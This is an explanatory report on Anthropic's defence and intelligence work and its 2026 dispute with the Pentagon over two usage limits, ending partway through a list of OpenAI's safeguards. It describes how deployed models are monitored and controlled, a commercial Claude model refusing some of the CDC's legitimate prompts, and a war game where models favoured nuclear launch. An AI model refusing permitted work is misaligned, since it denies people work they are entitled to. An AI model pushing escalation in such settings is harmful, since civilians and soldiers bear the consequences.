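# Anthropic's work for US defence and intelligence agencies, and the dispute over limits on its use

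## What did Anthropic supply to US defence and intelligence agencies, and on what terms?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These are AI systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write, analyse and carry out tasks on request. From 2024 Anthropic supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies under terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government barred its products and designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems.

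Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's arrangements with the agencies comes from filings in two court cases that the company brought. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected its challenge to a parallel designation under another statute. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

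Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its board weigh safety and social impact alongside profit. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) dates its government work to 2023, when the company began to assemble the partnerships and regulatory approvals that a supplier needs before an agency can run its software on a sensitive network. In 2024 it worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic says no other leading AI developer had done.

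### The route through Palantir and Amazon

Claude reached classified networks as part of another company's product. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, announced an arrangement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Anthropic provided the models, then Claude 3 and 3.5. Palantir built them into its AI Platform and hosted them in its own accredited environment. AWS supplied the cloud infrastructure and SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models.

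The environment was rated Impact Level 6. The Pentagon uses impact levels to grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Level 6 covers classified material up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models*, 2024). The intended work was mostly analytical. Palantir listed processing large volumes of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly in urgent situations. Palantir's announcement was a sales document, and its only performance figure came from an American insurer that had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

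AWS hosts Anthropic's models and also owns part of the company. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, names AWS and Google as the two holders of 10% or more of its stock.

This route later affected the legal position. A prime contractor contracts directly with the government and may build other firms' products into what it delivers. When Claude was supplied as part of a prime contractor's platform, the contractor accepted Anthropic's terms, and the Pentagon's users worked under them indirectly, through the contractor.

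### Claude Gov and the government's approvals

From March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers, again through partner platforms. Anthropic did not announce the models until June, when it wrote that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them and that it limited access to people who work in classified environments. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could operate in top secret settings. This claim comes from a single unnamed source, though it fits Anthropic's description. If correct, it would put Claude Gov a classification level above the 2024 arrangement.

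Anthropic said it had built the models based on feedback from government customers. It advertised them as better at reading intelligence and defence documents, more skilled in languages that matter to national security, and better at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Commercial models often decline material that looks sensitive, which hinders analysts whose job is to work with it.

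In April 2025 Palantir announced that Anthropic had joined FedStart, Palantir's programme for bringing other companies' software into government use, to deploy the Claude application. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products. The authorisation covered FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these are the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information and controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which agencies must still protect.

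The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, also granted Anthropic itself a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, which allowed it to support classified projects. The district court gave this some weight because the agency granted the clearance while Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force. A clearance is a judgement about whether a company can keep secrets, not an approval of its contract terms. Still, it weakens any argument that the Pentagon had long regarded those terms as a danger. The government's own record also shows no identified supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

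### The direct agreements of 2025

In July 2025 Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the department. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement" with a ceiling of $200 million, though the Pentagon had not committed to spending that much. Other transaction agreements are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, and the Pentagon uses them to test new technology quickly. Anthropic was to find out where its models could help most, build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data, and help anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

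CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under this programme on the same day, each with the same ceiling. It said it wanted all four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps. The announcement also said that generative models were already available in several Pentagon data platforms. One of these was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting software for the US military, which had Claude built into it.

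The official statements gave little detail about what the companies had promised. In September 2026, the news site The Intercept published contract records that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The records run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and cover the four July 2025 deals and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making. All four agreements provided for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other.

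Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the records appeared to be the first to show explicitly how closely the AI companies and the Pentagon worked together. They show that Anthropic was more than a distant vendor of general-purpose software. They reveal much less about the later dispute. Claude mattered most on classified networks, and when the article appeared, the government had produced a contract for OpenAI's deployment on those networks but not yet the equivalent documents for Anthropic.

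In the last of the 2025 agreements, announced in August, Anthropic and the GSA agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government. The district court called the product Claude Gov, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that only users in classified environments could have those models. The court also quoted a Department of Veterans Affairs message about "Claude for Government", so the civilian offering may well have been a different product with a similar name. The GSA ended the contract after the dispute broke out.

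Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Citing press reports, the company said in its complaint that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model (one of the most capable available) and, as of March 2026, the only one on its classified systems.

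### What protections remained on the military version

Anthropic relies on three layers of protection for commercial Claude, all of which were different for the military: training, safeguards that work while the model is running, and a usage policy, meaning the contract terms on what a customer may not do.

A model acquires its general dispositions, including its tendency to refuse, during training. Anthropic uses alignment techniques to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as all its models. But it wanted Claude Gov to behave differently, and said in its complaint that the model was less prone to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic published no refusal rates with the June 2025 announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference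 was.

Biddle found in the same contract records that the Pentagon had also sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using a general commercial model of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Presumably a disease-control agency asks about pathogens in ways that a model for the general public treats as suspect. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against the company, but the district court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix. The refusals are poor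 evidence of how Claude Gov behaved on a military network, because they came from a version made for the general public.

Claude Gov has much weaker real-time safeguards than Anthropic's commercial service. On the commercial service, Anthropic's systems can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change what the model does.

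Anthropic also loosened its usage policy. Its commercial policy forbids, among other things, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and monitoring people without their consent. A government addendum allowed agencies to use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. By January 2026, the terms that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Throughout, the military terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic kept these two prohibitions because it thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and the law too far behind the surveillance that AI makes possible.

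Both bans are narrower than they may sound. In its complaint, Anthropic described the weapons ban as covering lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". That wording would seem to allow a system in which Claude helps pick out targets and a person decides whether to strike. The surveillance ban covers only mass surveillance of Americans, and the terms expressly allowed foreign intelligence work.

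### How a model reaches a classified system

Commercial users reach Claude through a service that Anthropic runs and can change or cut off. Classified deployment follows a different process, which the district court described in some detail.

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it over, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Its role in the deployment ends there, apart from answering feedback and requests.
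2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model before anyone may use it operationally. They run security checks, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these evaluations.
3. Once approved, the model runs as a fixed object. It does not learn from use or drift on its own, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
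4. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model in the way that a software company sends out an update. To change anything it must train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely and goes through the same testing first.

A deployed Claude Gov may still decline a request because of how Anthropic trained it, but the software does not enforce the usage policy. Nothing in it checks whether a task counts as mass surveillance, and Anthropic cannot see the tasks. The two limits therefore bound the military only as contract terms. Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from the customer, the contractor or the press and, like any supplier, could then protest, sue or withhold the next model.

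This account rests on a declaration by an Anthropic executive. The company had an interest in showing that it had little control over deployed models, because the Pentagon had justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" and no visibility after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). No outside engineer appears to have publicly audited the claim. But the government runs the systems and was well placed to contradict it, and the district court found that the government had not rebutted the evidence. The administrative record described no technical way for Anthropic to access a deployed model, and by the summer of 2026 the government's lawyers had backed away from suggesting that there was one.

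## Why did Anthropic keep two limits, and why did the Pentagon reject them?

Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance first caused trouble in civilian law enforcement, months before the Pentagon dispute became public. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

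Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, complained that Anthropic's usage policy never defined "domestic surveillance", so the company could interpret the term broadly. They also suspected Anthropic of enforcing the policy selectively for political reasons. OpenAI's policy forbade only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that monitoring with legal authority was acceptable. Contractors could not always switch to a competitor, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

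The complaint about wording had some merit, because a ban on domestic surveillance that didn't define the term could cover a wiretap approved by a judge. The limit Anthropic later defended against the Pentagon was narrower and applied only to mass surveillance of Americans.

### The negotiation, autumn 2025 to February 2026

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took over its AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication, that he read the existing contracts and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". One term barred using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with physical weapons such as missiles or bombs. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for signing the first deals, although the Pentagon made its first direct agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, six months into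 President Trump's second term.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform Pentagon staff use to access commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two limits.

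In a podcast interview transcribed by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael listed bans on "battlefield management" and on defence against missile attack among the terms he objected to. If his description of the old contracts is right, Anthropic presumably gave up the bans on strike planning and battlefield management. It is less clear whether it also gave up a ban on missile defence, because Anthropic says that every draft it proposed allowed that use.

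On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand on Anthropic a general rule. In his AI strategy memorandum, he told Michael's office to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI. The memorandum also made it harder for Michael to compromise, since any exception for Anthropic would now depart from a department-wide order.

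Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The correspondence became public through the litigation. On 15 January Amodei set out the company's proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

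Meanwhile both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and press reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 15 February Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, telling Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Nine days later Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum.

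### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about surveillance starts from data that the government can already obtain lawfully. Location records, browsing histories and lists of social contacts reveal little when they sit in separate databases, and few agencies could have paid enough analysts to connect them for millions of people. A capable model removes that obstacle. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei claims that AI can now assemble such data into a comprehensive portrait of any American's life, and do so at scale. He has said that this could produce a picture of the "attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens".

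On this view, the law protected people partly because surveillance took so much work, and Congress never had to decide what should happen if it became easy. Anthropic also raised a more technical worry in the emails, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Anthropic's argument about weapons concerns reliability. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Without proper oversight, he said, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. He thought this put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it based this view on how it had trained and tested Claude.

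Some outside evidence suggests that language models behave badly in military settings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described a nuclear war game at King's College London in which many leading models, including versions of Claude, quickly favoured launching warheads. But a war game tests strategic choices, and a model that makes bad ones might still recognise a tank correctly, so the result only indirectly supports a claim about selecting and attacking targets.

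Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. Its objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger as models improved, because they would compile better dossiers, and only a change in the law would resolve it. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

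### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument was that the government, rather than a company, has the authority to decide how the military uses Claude. Voters elect the president, the president appoints the defence secretary, and Congress and the courts can hold both to account, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He wrote that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane.

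Officials also said the restrictions were unnecessary. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons. Michael said of surveillance that "we're not the FBI", and pointed to the policies, safety tests and regulators that already constrain the department. He was more open than Parnell about weapons. He said Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield, could not work without automation. Its space interceptors would have about 90 seconds to act.

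Although the department had no wish to do what the limits prohibited, Michael objected to a written promise because, he said, nobody can list the exceptions in advance. He described a swarm of hundreds of drones attacking a base at night, when only an automated laser could respond in time. He said Anthropic's negotiators granted an exception for that case, but then he had to think of another, and another. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department", he told Pirate Wires. This is a serious objection to any rule that bans a broad category and then allows specific exceptions. It applies more strongly to the weapons limit, where a defender may have seconds to act, than to the limit on mass surveillance, which takes time to organise.

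The Pentagon's third argument was that a restriction might fail troops during an operation. In early January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that used Palantir's software, which has Claude built in. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir about Claude's role. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier.

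Michael says Anthropic implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disliked an operation. Anthropic denies this and calls the conversation routine. The district court found that the government's record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the legality of the raid or something else. Neither side disputes that, before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how its tools had been used. There is therefore little evidence that Anthropic made a threat, although the Pentagon did depend on its software.

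### Did Anthropic ask for a telephone call?

The best-known allegation in the dispute concerns a hypothetical missile attack. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to "call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. In his memorandum justifying the designation, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

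Accounts of the exchange differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, placed it in early December and said it concerned hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. A defence official cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer described an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. In that account, Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out. Michael has said the time available was 90 seconds in one interview and two minutes in another, and says that 20 people in the room could confirm the exchange.

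Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract language would have let Claude support missile defence and similar uses, and Amodei repeated the offer to Hegseth in person on 24 February.

Someone at Anthropic may well have said "call me" during a long discussion of unlikely scenarios. The inconsistent details do not disprove that, since people often misremember dates and numbers. But a remark in a meeting is not a contractual demand, and the emails and drafts are better evidence of what Anthropic was asking for. The district court found no evidence that the company sought any restriction on the chain of operational decisions beyond its usage policy. By Michael's own account, Anthropic also accepted the drone case and came to accept missile defence, which suggests that it was willing to settle such exceptions in advance.

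### Does existing law already forbid these uses?

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. A person can satisfy the requirement by deciding how, when and where to deploy a weapon, without approving each shot.

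The directive requires developers to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and to show that they behave as commanders intend. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If Amodei is right that Claude is not reliable enough to choose targets, a weapon that relied on it to do so should fail these tests. The Pentagon could reasonably say that it already had a procedure for catching the danger that worried Anthropic.

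But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires notice of waivers, but none of these provisions prohibits the weapons.

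The law on surveillance leaves a wider gap. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past mobile-phone location records from the phone company. That case concerned records the government had compelled a company to hand over. It did not settle whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker, and agencies have maintained that they don't need one.

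When Michael said that the Pentagon is not the FBI, he overlooked the National Security Agency, which is part of his own department. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the agency acknowledged buying some records of domestic internet traffic. Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it limit what Pentagon intelligence units may collect and keep about Americans, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can revise them. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

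Michael did not deny that the Pentagon uses purchased data. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic itself buys databases and scrapes the internet "at mass scale", and asked why the Pentagon should not do the same. But a company that trains a model on personal data cannot arrest anyone or revoke a security clearance. Parameter, a secondary source, reported that the talks finally broke down over wording that would have prevented "analysis of bulk acquired data". If so, the surveillance dispute was about a practice that the Pentagon considered lawful and wanted to keep as an option.

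*Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, observed that the two limits cover areas where legal frameworks are weakest. No binding international treaty governs lethal autonomous weapons, and Congress does not appear to have turned either limit into law since the dispute began. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare, which Albergotti cited, argued that the deeper problem was that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive were haggling over rules that Congress should have set.

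The Pentagon was right that the law already constrained it, but "any lawful use" would have permitted more than the two limits did. It would have allowed autonomous weapons that passed an internal review, and probably also the analysis of purchased data about very large numbers of Americans.

### Is a contract term a veto?

The usage policy did not give Anthropic a veto over how the Pentagon used Claude, because Anthropic could not see the prompts or switch off a deployed model. If an officer had used Claude to intercept a missile in breach of the terms, the attempt would have been over long before anyone at Anthropic heard about it.

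Michael's fear of a refusal in combat did have some basis, because Fortune reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses through safeguards built into its models as well as through its contracts. But deleting a contract clause does not change how a model responds. The remedy for refusals is to test the model before relying on it, as the Pentagon was already doing, or to train a different one.

Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold or put conditions on a critical technology creates operational risk, even if the supplier has no kill switch and means no harm. Anthropic had this kind of leverage, largely because the Pentagon then had no other frontier model on its classified systems. This gave Anthropic bargaining power over future work, but not control over operations under way. A second supplier would have reduced the risk whatever Anthropic's contract said, and Michael said he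 wanted several suppliers on identical terms "because I need redundancy".

The aircraft comparison fits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Manufacturers tell customers what an aircraft cannot safely do, and the weapons limit resembles such a warning, although Anthropic wanted it to be binding. Claude may be very good at combining records about Americans, and Anthropic withheld it for that purpose mainly because of a judgement about what the government ought to be able to do. The Pentagon's complaint that a private company was setting public policy has more substance here. However, any supplier makes such a judgement when it decides what to sell, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude.

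### Do the limits permit too much?

The limits also attract the opposite criticism. During the 2026 war with Iran, an attack hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US strike and said it killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. The US military was using Claude during the war, and Ma reported in March that AI was helping it identify potential targets quickly.

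In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike. If it had, he said, that use would not have broken the company's limits. His answer follows from the narrow wording of the weapons limit, which does not cover a strike that a person approves, even if Claude helped choose the target and the target was a school.

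Critics can fairly reply that human approval may protect people very little. An officer who must review a long list of suggested targets in a short time may simply confirm what the software proposes. Paul Dean of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative raised the same problem about nuclear decisions, asking in comments to The Philadelphia Inquirer how far AI will influence the person who remains in the loop. Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons limit was that Claude makes mistakes, and a hurried reviewer can approve those mistakes without catching them.

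Amodei had set out the principle behind his position in February, when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Claiming a right to judge individual strikes would have brought the company much closer to the veto that Michael accused it of seeking. Because it did not claim that right, its contract gave it no say over how carefully people checked the targets that Claude helped them find.

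## What did the government do after Anthropic refused?

Amodei had reason to deny that Anthropic objected to particular operations, because Pentagon officials believed the company had raised such an objection after the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

### The questions about the Venezuela raid

*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two people who said the military used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations, though Axios could not establish what Claude did. No Americans died. Cuba and Venezuela said they lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel.

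*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive took the official to mean that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. A senior administration official gave a similar account in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026). He said Anthropic had asked whether Claude was used in the raid, and had raised the question "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove" because people had been shot.

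Anthropic called this account false. Its spokesman said the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had talked to industry partners only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic denied that anyone had expressed concern in the conversation, but did not deny that the conversation took place. The Palantir executive inferred the disapproval, and the public learned of it at third hand, through anonymous officials. Michael later cited the episode in his memorandum justifying the designation, writing that the contractor's terms "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned. The court record doesn't name the operation, so the link to the Maduro raid rests on press reports.

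Albergotti thought Claude had played no meaningful part in the capture. People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of its custom applications. Even so, the episode damaged trust. In mid-February a department official told Fox News that the Pentagon might require all its vendors and contractors to certify that they used no Anthropic models. Another official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

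### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. The government has not disputed Heck's account of the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

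Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government require companies to put defence orders first. He said he could use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

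These threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation would mean that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems, while compulsion would mean that the military could not do without it. Both make more sense as pressure on Anthropic to sign. Hegseth may have valued the software and distrusted the supplier, but a department that really feared sabotage would have little reason to force the company it suspected to keep delivering models.

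Anthropic refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) opens by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, then explains why the company would keep the two limits. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand, but O'Brien (2026) reported that the company said it was not walking away from the talks.

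### What Trump and Hegseth ordered

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He allowed a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on the products. He wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period, he would use the full power of the presidency, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

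A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and requiring the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. He also extended the ban to private business, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military supplier, from hosting Claude for ordinary businesses. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

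The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth, dated 3 March, that designated it under section 3252. The letter excluded Anthropic's products from procurements for national security systems, whether the company supplied them directly or as a subcontractor. The exclusion was immediate and permanent, and Anthropic had 30 days to appeal within the department. A notice under section 4713, the broader statute, also arrived on 4 March.

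That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract. He thanked him for sending a draft so quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He appears to have attached new wording, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Two days earlier, in his memorandum, he had described Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose models might contain hidden backdoors. Perhaps he wanted a settlement that would make the designation unnecessary. If so, he thought a contract could resolve a danger he had just called unacceptable, even though new wording would do nothing about a backdoor.

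The Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and said Anthropic would go to court. The company filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

### How agencies and customers reacted

Civilian agencies began cutting access within hours of Trump's post. On 27 February the GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to use Claude.

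The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security followed in the first days of March, along with parts of NASA and the Commerce Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Few of these agencies had any role in military operations. Anthropic could not show that a handful of other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had taken part.

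The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Defence contractors started reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to drop it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no connection to the dispute.

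Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood in full, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, and assumed that the ban would apply as broadly as Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. But by then the California court had suspended the orders, from 26 March, so the growth is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would have lost under an unrestricted ban.

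Trade associations representing other contractors told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Many members had built Claude into their products, or had used it to make them, and did not know whether the ban covered that work. Government lawyers later narrowed the designation. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that it would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or stop contractors with an ordinary licence from using it to write software for a military system. The Pentagon could still forbid that military use separately.

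### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI listed three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two prohibitions closely resembled the limits Hegseth had just punished Anthropic for keeping.

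However, OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. Its contract let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. For protection beyond the law, OpenAI relied mainly on how it would deploy the models:

- The models would run only in the cloud. OpenAI would not put them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone.
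- OpenAI would run its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag prohibited requests), and could update it.
- OpenAI staff would stay involved in the deployment as an additional check.

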